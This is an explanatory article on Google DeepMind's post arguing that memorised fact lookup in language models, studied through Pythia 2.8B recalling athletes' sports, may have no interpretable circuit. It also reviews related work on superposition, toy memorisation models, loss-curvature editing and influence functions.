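# "How to Think About Interpreting Memorisation": the Google DeepMind argument about memorised facts in language models

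## The failed attempt to explain how a model recalls athletes' sports

"How to Think About Interpreting Memorisation" is a post about what it would mean to understand how a neural network looks up memorised facts. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind published it in December 2023 as the fourth of five posts on how language models recall facts. They work in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs from the numbers inside it. In the first three posts, they describe trying to do this for one simple kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. The attempt largely failed, and in the fourth post they ask what to conclude from that.

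### Tokens, neurons and features

Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Michael" and "Jordan" are one token each. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector at each token position as input and adds something to it. Researchers call this updated vector the residual stream. Pythia 2.8B, the model in the experiment, has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 2,560 entries at each position.

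Each layer has two parts. The attention heads carry information between positions, so that the position of "Jordan" can receive information about "Michael". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, using about 10,000 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and applies a non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream.

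A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "the first name is Michael" or "plays basketball". Many features correspond to directions in the residual stream, so a linear classifier, known as a probe, can detect them. A circuit is an explanation of the network as a graph of simple operations on features that people can understand. To test whether a component belongs in the circuit for some task, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output with an average or with its output on an unrelated prompt, and check whether the model's answer gets worse.

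This works well when only a few components are involved. MLP layers are harder because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting features share them. Each feature is then spread across many neurons that also take part in other features. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) chose to study facts because they expected a lot of superposition there, as they explain in *Fact Finding*, the opening post of the series. There is always another fact worth storing, so training rewards compression. Facts about different people are also easy to compress, since the model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token.

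### Cutting the model down to five layers

The team tested Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task for a large number of athletes, on the names of several thousand baseball, basketball and American football players from Wikidata. Each prompt began with one worked example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, so that the model would answer with a sport without favouring any of the three. The team kept the roughly 1,500 athletes for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the right answer. They point out that this filter introduces some bias. If the model guessed at random for a thousand athletes, about 333 guesses would be right, and the 50% threshold reduces the number of lucky guesses in the dataset but doesn't eliminate them. The filter also means that the full model scores 100% on the dataset by construction.

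In the second post, the Google DeepMind researchers worked backwards from the answer by swapping one component's output at a time for the one it gives on an athlete from a different sport, and measuring how far this pushed the final prediction away from the right sport. Only a small group of heads in the middle and later layers mattered, and they mostly attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of the name. So the sport is already present at "Jordan", before the words "the sport of". When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout for the three sports, which they computed from the weights of one head in that layer that stood out, without training on any data, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

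The team then applied the same readout to earlier layers, and by layer 6 it recovered the sport about 90% of the time. It worked nearly as well when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, without the golf example, so the lookup happens whether or not the context calls for a sport. Ablating all the attention heads from layer 2 onwards also did little harm. These two simplifications leave a plain stack of MLP layers after the first two layers. Stopping this stack at layer 6 gives 85% accuracy, and adding more layers raises it to as much as 94%. The team still stopped at layer 6 because they believed the later layers mostly amplify an answer found earlier.

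For two-token names, the first two layers do little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. Ablating MLP layer 1 reduced accuracy by about four percentage points. The team could also freeze the attention heads' patterns, so that they no longer varied with the name, with little further loss.

The part left to explain was small and well-defined. Five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6 and containing about 50,000 neurons, take the sum of two name vectors and produce the sport in a form that a linear readout can recover. The broad picture also holds beyond Pythia. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reused the sports data on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and in each model they found layers over which a probe's accuracy at reading the sport climbs rapidly.

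### Why adding the names is not enough

The five layers must compute something nonlinear, because no linear function of the two names can give the right answers. Suppose the score for basketball were a number for the first name plus a number for the surname. The scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both play basketball, would then add up to the same total as those of the invented players Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the same four numbers go into each total. If both real players scored above some threshold, at least one of the invented players would too. But a model should be able to recall that the real players play basketball without giving the same answer for an invented one.

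So the network has to compute something like a logical AND, checking that the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan. A single neuron can do this. If each of its two inputs is 1 when the name is present and 0 when it is absent, then max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1) equals 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise. Pythia's neurons use a smoother function of roughly this shape, called GELU. It was unclear how the names of 1,500 athletes were distributed across 50,000 such neurons. In the third post, the team tested two hypotheses, stated in a strong form so that experiments could refute them.

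### Recognising a name in one step

The team called their first hypothesis single-step detokenisation, where detokenisation means merging raw tokens into a concept. Under this hypothesis, each neuron computes an AND directly on the two name vectors and adds all the model's facts about that person to the residual stream. The neurons are in superposition, meaning that each one fires for many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron that fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan computes something like "(Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan)", so it also fires for Tim Jordan. Such errors matter little as long as each athlete has a different set of neurons, because the correct facts add up across the set and the noise averages out.

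On this account, a single layer could do the whole lookup, and the five layers would work in parallel without using one another's results. Google DeepMind's researchers tested this by cutting the path between each pair of MLP layers. They gave the later layer the earlier one's average output instead of its actual output, while the rest of the model still received the actual output. Performance dropped significantly, most of all for paths starting at layer 2. This doesn't rule out the account, because layer 2 might make the same fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might depend on that change. Cutting the path would then lower performance even though layer 2 had contributed nothing to the lookup.

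The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, since recognising the name is the same operation each time. The team tested this with nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, including his team, his shirt number, the year the NBA drafted him and his part in the film *Space Jam*. They ablated each neuron in the five layers, one at a time, and recorded the change in the log-probability of each correct answer. For almost every pair of facts, the neurons' effects on the two answers were very weakly correlated. Only the draft year (1984) and the year of an Olympic appearance (1992) showed a moderate correlation, perhaps because both answers are years. This result would be weak evidence on its own, because it comes from one extremely famous man and a network can sometimes compensate for the loss of a single neuron. Other models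 may well have single neurons that give access to many facts about one entity. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) later reported such neurons in Qwen2.5-7B.

The third test went at the AND itself. For any quantity in the network, the team defined a "non-linear excess":

excess = (value for Michael Jordan) − (average for other first names with Jordan) − (average for Michael with other surnames) + (average for names with neither)

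A quantity that only adds up contributions from the two names has an excess of 0. A perfect AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and an OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The team computed the averages over every combination of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. For each neuron, they then measured how much the excess grew from the input to the output of its GELU. This separates neurons that compute the AND from neurons that amplify an AND computed by an earlier neuron.

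If the hypothesis were right, the neurons that write directly to the readout would account for nearly all of the excess that appears there. Their median share was about 23%, so most of the recognition happens earlier in the model, and these neurons build on it. The team were wary of relying on this measure because it is built from differences between differences and involves many subjective choices about how to filter neurons, but they say the result held across the variants they tried. It also agrees with the path ablations, which tested the hypothesis in a different way, and together the experiments largely rule out the strong form of the one-step account.

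### Scrambling the name, then looking it up

If the layers do build on one another, there must be an intermediate representation. The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", was the simplest account of it the team could find. In computing, a hash function turns any input into an output that looks random, so that similar inputs no longer have similar outputs. The first few MLP layers would do this to the summed name vectors, giving "Michael Jordan" a representation almost unrelated to those of "Michael Smith" or "Tim Jordan". Later neurons could then look up the scrambled names. For example, a baseball neuron could have input weights equal to the sum of the scrambled vectors of all baseball players. This design would fail with unscrambled names, because the neuron would also fire for names that combine one player's first name with another's surname.

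Hash and lookup fits the results on Michael Jordan's nine facts, since separate neurons can look up his sport and his team. But in its strong form, it requires the early layers to scramble names without regard to meaning. A probe for sport should then do no better than chance until the lookup begins, and improve suddenly at that point. The team trained probes after each layer on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits. Accuracy was already about 50% on the summed name vectors, against 33% for chance, probably because some surnames are distinctive enough to indicate the sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly through the layers. The largest increase, between layers 4 and 5, suggests some specialisation, but nothing like a clean division between scrambling and lookup.

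MLP layers produce larger outputs for the names of real athletes than for made-up combinations, and they do so as early as layer 1, before the five-layer stack begins. This is also evidence against blind scrambling, which should treat both kinds of name alike. The team had half expected this result, because even if a network arrived at pure scrambling at some point in its training, further training would push those early layers to start storing something useful about the names they process.

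One result does support the idea that the MLP layers scramble names. If a layer preserved the additive structure of names, the midpoint of its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would coincide with the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between two such midpoints and divided it by the distance they got when arbitrary unknown names replaced the swapped ones. A ratio of 0% means that the layer fully preserves the additive structure, and 100% means that the swapped names are no closer to the originals than arbitrary names are. The ratio was 60% to 70% for most of the MLP layers. Any non-linear function will break additive structure to some extent, but the ratio was only 20% to 40% when the team randomly shuffled the layers' weights, so training seems to have increased the effect. This shows only that the layers scramble names to some degree, and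 they may be doing much else as well.

The team found one neuron with a clear role among the 50,000, neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045). It responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Given one of each at random, its activation is higher for the baseball player about 89% of the time. When the team replaced its output with its average, the model's loss on baseball players, a penalty for giving the right answer low probability, rose from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron amplifies a baseball signal already in the residual stream. But when the team removed the component of its input weights that picks up that signal, its activation was still higher for the baseball player 83% of the time, so it seems to do some lookup of its own too. Outside the athlete data, it also responds to less obvious text, such as the word "External" in the "External Links" heading of Wikipedia articles.

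The team tried to remove from each athlete's vector everything it shared with the vectors of the roughly 1,500 other athletes, then fed the remainder to the baseball neuron. The neuron still picked out baseball players about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One team member first took this as a sign that the neuron looks up individual athletes. But each athlete's vector is noisy, so this method does not fully remove a shared baseball signal, and the leftover signal could explain the result just as well.

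The team was left with a weaker version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers mostly scramble their input but also carry some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. Their evidence broadly supports this version, but it is compatible with so many results that they could think of hardly any experiment that would refute it. They still had no full account of how the five layers find the right sport.

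### Limits of the study, and the advice to treat early layers as a black box

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only 1,500 facts in layers with 50,000 neurons, so many different explanations of what the neurons do could fit the data. They also expected Pythia 2.8B to have stored more than 50,000 facts in all, so recalling athletes' sports is a small part of what these neurons do. They studied one type of fact in one model, and recall might work differently when it takes several steps of reasoning. Their two hypotheses came largely from Nanda's intuitions, and a great many others were possible. Most of the work predates the wide use of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into more readable features. The team guessed that these would have helped narrow down the hypotheses but would not have shown how the weights do the computation.

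The researchers gave up after six or seven person-months. By then they suspected that the lookup might be uninterpretable in principle, the position they argue for in the fourth post, though they say they were far from ruling out an explanation. Nanda later called the project's results "fairly negative", but he still counts its circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusts most.

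The team recommends thinking of these layers as producing "multi-token embeddings" and no longer trying to work out how they do so. A language model's first step is already a lookup table, with one vector for each of some 50,000 tokens, and nobody asks what algorithm gives the token "Jordan" its vector. On this view, the early MLP layers extend the table to names and phrases of several tokens. At the last token of "Michael Jordan", they build a representation of the whole name, with directions that represent playing basketball, being an athlete, belonging to the Chicago Bulls and so on. Researchers can still study what these directions represent and how later layers use them. The team expected most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in those later layers.

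The advice assumes that early layers do little except process the last few tokens. In the fifth post, the Google DeepMind team checked this on ordinary text by deleting everything except the most recent tokens and comparing the residual stream with the original. The two were much more alike in early layers than in later ones, but even with ten tokens of context they were usually not close to identical, so the assumption holds only roughly. The team also concede in a footnote that treating the early layers as a black box makes it hard to be sure of having found every fact those layers add. Their partial remedy is to measure how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts can account for.

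## What counts as pure memorisation

In the fourth post, Google DeepMind's researchers suggest that they failed partly because of the kind of task they had chosen. They define a fact lookup as a map from a set of entities to one or more sets of attributes, such as from athletes' names to their sports and teams. Almost any labelled dataset fits this definition, but the researchers distinguish facts from other data because known facts don't help you work out new ones.

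In a pure memorisation task, all you can learn about new examples from the ones you have seen is how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. If 40% of the athletes in a dataset play baseball, you can guess baseball for every new name and be right 40% of the time, but you can't do better by studying the dataset further. In a generalisation task, you can learn rules from the examples that also work on new inputs. Both definitions describe the task and not the network, which may memorise answers even when it could have learned a rule.

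### Coloured points and a checkerboard

The post illustrates the difference with two sets of blue and red points on a plane, where the task is to predict each point's colour from its position. For one set, the researchers drew the positions from a two-dimensional bell curve and chose every colour at random. A point's neighbours don't help predict its colour, so the only way to get all the colours right is to store them one by one. In the other set, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern. You can predict a new point's colour by finding its cluster and choosing the colour most points there have. Toy networks don't all learn this exact rule, but divide up the plane in different ways that all work for new points, depending on their size and random starting weights.

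A microfeature is a highly specific description of an input, such as "is point number 12" or "is Michael Jordan". It applies to one example or a few closely related ones, so it isn't much use for generalising. A macrofeature is a general description that many examples share, such as "lies in the top-left cluster" for the checkerboard, and it could help with generalising if it is relevant to the task. Every finite dataset has microfeatures, because you can always number the examples. But the randomly coloured points have no macrofeature except the colour itself, which is what the network has to predict.

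The researchers borrow their idea of pure memorisation from statistical physics. The microstate of a gas gives the position and velocity of every molecule, while its macrostate gives only measurable quantities such as pressure, volume and temperature. You can predict how far a gas will expand on heating from the macrostate alone. Similarly, a network can generalise by treating two inputs alike if they match in the ways that matter. A memorisation problem is like a question about the gas that you can answer only if you know its microstate.

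Many athletes are called George, so "first name is George" is a macrofeature, but it is irrelevant because it hardly helps to predict the sport. "Plays basketball" is a relevant macrofeature, but the network starts from the name and can only get this feature by doing the lookup. The same is true of any feature that builds on the answer, such as "plays basketball and is taller than 6'8"". Google DeepMind's researchers therefore count only features that are available to the model while it is doing the lookup. Otherwise the answer would be a relevant macrofeature of every task, and no task would be pure memorisation.

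This cut-off is less clear in a real network such as Pythia, where the answer emerges gradually. Nanda and colleagues treat the noisy early version of the sport as a partial sum of the final answer, not as a separate feature. That seems reasonable, but it means you have to decide where the lookup ends before you can say which features it can use.

### Rules of thumb and their exceptions

Many tasks fall between the two extremes. You can usually form the plural of an English noun by adding "s", but you have to memorise that "child" becomes "children". The post calls this memorisation with rules of thumb. Earlier examples help somewhat with new ones, but perfect accuracy still requires some memorisation. Another example is a checkerboard with a few points of the wrong colour in each cluster.

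The post's other example gives each point both a colour and a shape. Neither follows from the point's position, but blue points are nearly always circles and red points nearly always crosses. Memorising the two facts together should therefore take fewer bits than memorising them separately. Suppose there are 1,000 points, half of them blue, and the shape matches the colour 95% of the time. Storing the colours takes 1,000 bits, and storing the shapes separately takes another 1,000. If the colours are already known, the shapes take only about 286 more bits.

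This example doesn't fit the definition very well. If you know neither the colour nor the shape of a new point, you can learn from the old points only how common each combination of the two is. That is a base rate, which pure memorisation allows. The correlation helps with a new point only if you already know its colour or its shape.

Memorisation with rules of thumb also differs from a task with random answers, even though the data can look the same. A cluster might contain nine blue points and one red point. If each colour is random, the best prediction for any point in the cluster is a 90% probability of blue, and a network that learns this has generalised perfectly. If the red point's colour is a fixed fact, like "children" being the plural of "child", a perfect network has to answer red for that point and blue for the others.

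The team chose athletes' sports because the task seemed close to pure memorisation, but the names do contain some hints. Some surnames are distinctive, and a name's cultural origin can make some sports more likely than others. Google DeepMind found in the second post, however, that the last token of the name doesn't determine the sport for most athletes. The probes' modest accuracy on the summed name vectors gives a rough idea of how much the hints help, though a non-linear classifier might do better. Keeping only athletes whose sport the model got right may also have favoured names with helpful hints. Even so, the researchers think heuristics like these could not come close to the model's accuracy, so they ignore them for practical purposes.

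### Canary strings and Michael Jordan

Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher, suggested canary strings as a purer case in a comment on the first post. A canary string is a unique run of random characters that people put in a document so that they can later check whether a model has trained on it. Language models can often recite these strings, and Chan could see no macrofeature that would help them. If the characters are random hexadecimal digits, a model can learn the base rate for the sixteen possible digits, but to get the right one it needs to recognise the exact text that came before.

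Many passages may still share some of the mechanisms for reciting text. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports compact circuits, containing at most 5% of a model's connections, for starting and continuing the recitation of memorised text. Only the circuits for starting can do both. This is weak evidence about canary strings, though, because ordinary text, unlike a canary string, has grammar and a topic that help the model predict what comes next.

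In the same comment, Chan called "Michael Jordan" a macrofeature and thought a wide enough sparse autoencoder would find it. Nanda and colleagues also thought such a feature was fairly likely to exist, but their fourth post uses "is Michael Jordan" as the standard example of a microfeature. Both labels make sense, because whether a feature is micro or macro depends on the dataset and the task. This feature picks out only one example in a list of 1,500 athletes, but it is true of a great many passages in a language model's training text and helps predict words in new ones. The distinction matters for the post's argument about circuits, because if a model first recognises Michael Jordan and then retrieves his sport, recognising him is an intermediate step that people can understand.

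A similar disagreement came up in a LessWrong discussion of an earlier Anthropic paper. One commenter argued that a model which can recite a Bible verse has learned a real feature of its data, because the verse occurs in many documents. Another suggested measuring memorisation by how much worse a model does on a document when that document is left out of training. By this measure, a document with many near-copies hardly counts as memorised, since the copies make up for its absence. If you also removed the near-copies, and then everything on the same topic, you would at some point be measuring generalisation, so on this view memorisation and generalisation differ by degree.

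### Toy networks that store single examples

The Anthropic paper was *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* by Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023). They trained small networks to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two, and then to reconstruct the list. Each number was zero with a probability of 99.9%, so a typical input had about ten active features. The network computed

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

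where x is the input, h is the compressed version, x′ is the reconstruction, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction in the two-dimensional space, and the examples formed a regular polygon. With many examples, it gave directions to five of the 10,000 features, in a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. In between, neither pattern was clear, and more training data made the loss on new data worse before it got better, an effect called double descent.

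Henighan and colleagues called the two kinds of direction "single data point features" and "generalizing features", which correspond closely to microfeatures and macrofeatures. Useful macrofeatures existed in this task, but the network had too few examples to make learning them worthwhile. Finding microfeatures in a network therefore doesn't prove that its task was pure memorisation.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the results, although his networks needed about 20,000 examples to start generalising, compared with 5,000 for Anthropic's. They began to generalise once the dataset contained each feature roughly ten times. He also repeated some examples. In a dataset of 30,000, an example that appeared five times replaced one of the five general features.

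Jermyn gave a rough argument for when this should happen. Suppose there are T examples and N features, each active with probability p. Learning one feature helps about Tp times. Memorising an example that appears R times helps with about Np features each time, or RNp in total. So memorising is the better use of space when RNp > Tp, which simplifies to R > T/N. In his experiments, the boundary was near 0.4 × T/N for larger values of T/N, but at low values the networks needed more than T/N repeats to memorise an example. Facts about famous people appear many times in training text, so by this argument a language model could benefit from storing them individually even while it learns general features.

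These networks are very small, and Anthropic's researchers chose conditions that would make the effect as strong as possible. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, took a first step towards a more realistic case by studying a network that classifies handwritten digits. A few training images each had almost 100 times as much of the network's representation to themselves as a typical image did, and these images tended to be outliers. Olah considered this suggestive but far from conclusive.

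### Finding memorisation from loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for signs of memorisation in the weights of a full language model. They used loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss rises when you change its weights in a given direction. Earlier work had found high curvature for individual memorised examples, because a small change to the weights is enough to break the memory. Averaged over many examples, the directions used for memorisation have low curvature, because each memory depends on its own directions and changing one of them affects few examples. Directions that many inputs use keep a moderate curvature.

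To estimate the curvature, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each MLP weight matrix, they recorded the incoming activations a and the loss gradients g at the output, and computed the averages A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. They then split the weight matrix into components that each read from one eigenvector of A and write to one eigenvector of G. If the two eigenvalues are μ and λ, the component's curvature is approximately λμ. They kept the components with the highest curvature and set the rest to zero.

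They applied this edit to three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The model had been able to recite 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly, and afterwards it could recite 3.4%. For famous historical quotes, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, the figure fell to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Type of task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
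|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Merullo and colleagues also tested an image classifier that they had trained with random labels for 10% of its images. These images are exceptions to a general rule. After the edit, the model gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of them, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Removing the exceptions left the rule in place, much as someone who forgot the irregular plural "children" might say "childs".

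Factual recall falls between reasoning and recitation. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that a fact such as the capital of France is precise and specialised but isn't tied to one sequence of words. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but changed by only a few points for some of the most common types of fact, such as a country's largest city. This may be another effect of the dataset, since a fact that appears in thousands of passages can look like shared structure.

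However, curvature doesn't show whether a task is pure memorisation in Google DeepMind's sense. Addition follows a general rule, yet arithmetic lost more accuracy than factual recall did. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions might contain precise, sophisticated structure rather than memories. Curvature can also be a poor guide to the memorisation of individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image-generating diffusion models, a related measure shows when a model has shifted to memorising, but not how often it copies a particular training image.

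The edit was also in layers 23 to 25, whereas Pythia looks up an athlete's sport in layers 2 to 6. If OLMo-2 looks up facts equally early, the edit may have damaged the later steps that turn a stored fact into an answer and left the lookup intact.

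## The argument that memorised lookup has no circuit to find

In the fourth post, Google DeepMind's researchers argue that a pure memorisation task leaves no circuit of the usual kind to find. They don't number their steps, and they leave the last premise implicit, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A pure memorisation task has no relevant macrofeatures, so no general property of the inputs helps to predict the answer.
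2. On a finite set of inputs, every neuron's output is exactly a weighted sum of microfeatures, which makes each neuron a lookup table.
3. A model has no need to represent irrelevant macrofeatures in order to do the task.
4. To explain a network as a circuit, you need intermediate states that you can describe more briefly than by writing out their tables.

The Google DeepMind researchers conclude that the only full explanation of the lookup is the complete list of inputs and outputs. They are not very surprised, because a lookup table has no internal structure to interpret, and they see no reason to expect an MLP that does the same job to be more interpretable.

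### Two neurons and four athletes

An invented example with two neurons shows what such a network might look like inside.

| Athlete | Sport | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | basketball | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aaron Judge | baseball | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| George Brett | baseball | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Tim Duncan | basketball | 1 | 0 | 1 |

You can write neuron 1 as 3 × (is LeBron James) + 2 × (is Aaron Judge) + 0 × (is George Brett) + 1 × (is Tim Duncan), where each bracket equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. No threshold on either neuron alone gives the right sport for more than three of the four players, but the sign of neuron 1 minus neuron 2 gives the right sport for all four. Although the network is perfectly accurate, you can only describe what neuron 1 responds to by listing the values in its column.

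The post describes training on such a task as solving a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the combined tables must give a high value for one sport and a low value for the other. Many tables satisfy these constraints. If you filled both neuron columns with random decimals between 0 and 3, the difference would have the right sign for all four athletes one time in 16, and nearly all of the tables that worked would look as arbitrary as the numbers above.

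People can also easily see meaning where there is none. The two neurons add up to 5 for James and Judge, who were both still playing in 2020, and to 1 for Brett and Duncan, who had both retired, so the sum could be mistaken for a "recent player" feature. Some description will usually fit four athletes by chance, though this would be much less likely with 1,500. Even if the feature were real, it would be irrelevant to the network's answer, which depends only on the difference between the two neurons.

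### Whether the premises hold

Real tasks rarely involve only pure memorisation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on English Wikipedia and gave it multiple-choice questions about pairs of entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For the facts it had learned, they deleted every sentence that named both entities, and sentences that named only one of them unless that entity was very common. A new model trained on the remaining text scored 17.3%, compared with 20.5% for the original, and still got right about 400 of the roughly 660 facts the original had known. It may have got some of these by guessing common answers, which pure memorisation allows, and some supporting sentences probably slipped past the filter. Even so, it is hard to find a real fact that a model could only have learned from the text that states it.

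Google DeepMind's researchers accept that many tasks mix memorisation with rules of thumb. They think it makes sense to look for the macrofeatures behind the rules, but they expect the argument to apply to any exceptions the model has to memorise. This narrows the conclusion without refuting it. It also assumes that you can separate the rules from the memorisation inside a network, which may be difficult. For example, the baseball neuron in Pythia seemed to amplify an earlier signal and also do some lookup.

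The claim that every neuron is a lookup table is correct, but on finite data it applies to every network, including those that generalise. As the post points out, you could describe a network that classifies handwritten digits by listing each neuron's output for all 70,000 images in MNIST, the standard collection. Some neurons in an image classifier also have a more useful description, such as "vertical edge on the left". Because the existence of a table doesn't rule out a better description, the argument needs its other premises to do so.

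The complete list of answers also explains little. It records what Pythia outputs for 1,500 athletes but not how it produces those outputs, and any other network that gave the same answers would have the same list. Tables for the individual neurons would explain more, but with about 50,000 neurons they would contain about 75 million numbers. Neither kind of table covers names outside the 1,500.

The third premise is that a model has no need to represent irrelevant macrofeatures, but it may do so anyway. The team found some in Pythia, such as "first name is George", which stays in the residual stream through all five layers of the lookup. The researchers reply that such features explain little about how the model finds the sport. That seems right for a feature that is just carried along, but a feature that is useless by itself can be essential in combination with others. The network has to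 combine the two halves of a name to find the sport, so features that are irrelevant one at a time can still be meaningful steps in the lookup.

One commenter on the series speculated that a model might also use irrelevant features as mnemonics. The commenter gave the example of a person learning to read base64, a way of writing data as text, who might remember that "VA==" stands for the letter T by thinking of VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax. The mnemonic wouldn't help with any other letter, but it would be an intermediate step that people could understand.

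### A readable circuit made of microfeatures

Even if all four premises are true, a circuit that people could read might still exist. Suppose a network had one neuron for each athlete. The Michael Jordan neuron would fire only when the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan, and would then add "basketball" to the residual stream. The table for this neuron has 1,500 entries, but "is Michael Jordan" describes it completely, so it satisfies the fourth premise. A description of the whole circuit would be about as long as the list of answers, but unlike the list, it would explain how the network works. For instance, we could predict from it that removing one neuron would erase only one athlete's sport.

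Nanda and colleagues acknowledge in the opening post that a network could have one neuron per entity, but they say this seems highly inefficient. One neuron per athlete would use only 3% of the 50,000 neurons, but the model has many other facts to store. Yona and colleagues reported single-entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that real models may still use something like this design for some entities.

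The argument therefore also needs a premise about which solutions training favours. The team sees training as a giant exercise in curve fitting, and thinks there are probably many dense, unreadable ways to fit a list of arbitrary facts. They expect a readable solution only where the problem has some structure that training can exploit. The four-athlete example partly supports this, since tidy columns are a tiny share of the columns that work. But training doesn't pick at random from all the solutions that fit, so we can't tell which kind a network will learn just by counting them.

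The team also trained toy networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random labels, a task where nothing about the integers hints at the label. They found these networks no easier to interpret than Pythia, with no sparsity or meaningful intermediate states. Chan noticed that the fourth post doesn't include these experiments, and the researchers told him they had left them out because the results were uniformly negative. The results are some direct evidence that training doesn't favour readable solutions, but without a published account, other researchers can't judge how thorough the search was.

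The post's wording varies in strength. Its opening summary says the argument rules out any circuit explanation of pure lookup except the full table. Later it says, more cautiously, that the lack of macrofeatures "seems to preclude" a standard circuit. Nanda and colleagues' summary of the post says only that there is "little reason to expect meaningful intermediate representations".

The premises support only the weakest of these versions. They show that the task doesn't force a network to have readable structure, but not that such structure is impossible. A network can't compress arbitrary answers. If 1,500 athletes are split at random among three sports, storing the answers takes about 2,400 bits, whatever the method. But a simple mechanism can still look up arbitrary answers. The numbers in a printed phone book follow no rule, yet the way to find one is easy to explain because the names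 are in alphabetical order. A network could organise its memories in some equally simple way.

### Explaining how the lookup is organised

The post suggests looking for this kind of structure. The network may resemble a model made by bagging, a method that trains many classifiers on random samples of the data and combines their votes. Each neuron would be a weak classifier, right only slightly more often than chance, and the errors would mostly cancel out in the sum if they were independent. For example, if 1,001 independent classifiers are each right 55% of the time, their majority vote is right about 99.9% of the time.

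A bagging explanation would make predictions without assigning a meaning to any neuron. For example, removing a random tenth of the neurons should do little harm, and no neuron should depend much on another. The path ablations in the third post are evidence against the simplest version, because the five layers did depend on one another's outputs. When a reader asked whether the layers might be repeating the same computation in different forms, Nanda cited this result as a reason to doubt it. Neurons within a single layer could still behave like a bagged model.

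Google DeepMind's researchers doubted that this approach would work well. They knew of no efficient way to search through hypotheses about organisation, and whenever they refuted one, many similar ones remained that were often harder to refute. They worried that this would lead to an endless series of ad hoc hypotheses. They also doubted that such an explanation would be useful, because knowing that a lookup resembles bagging might not help with any practical use of interpretability if the intermediate states still have no meaning.

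In a comment on the first post, Roger Dearnaley proposed starting from Pythia's five layers, changing one athlete's sport in the training data, retraining with a penalty on changes to the weights, and seeing which weights moved. Repeating this for many athletes should show how widely the model spreads each fact, and might distinguish bagging from other schemes. Nanda replied that you can't tell from retraining whether you have edited the old fact or added a new one that overrides it. He said this had happened with ROME, a method for editing facts in language models.

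### Tracing answers back to the training data

The post's other suggestion is to ask why a model gives an answer instead of how it finds it, by looking for the training examples responsible. An influence function estimates how the model's loss on a question would change if you removed one training document and trained the model again. Retraining once per document would be far too expensive, so researchers approximate the effect with gradients:

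influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here ∇L(q) and ∇L(d) are the gradients of the loss on the question and on the document, and H is a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Roughly, a document scores highly if a training step on it would improve the answer to the question.

The Google DeepMind team thought that tracing answers back to training examples might be uninteresting for a network trained only to memorise a list, because you already know which example taught it each answer. They had more hope for language models, which memorise facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives this some support. It reports that models rely more on individual documents for factual questions than for reasoning, and that the documents behind factual answers are more specific and less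 common.

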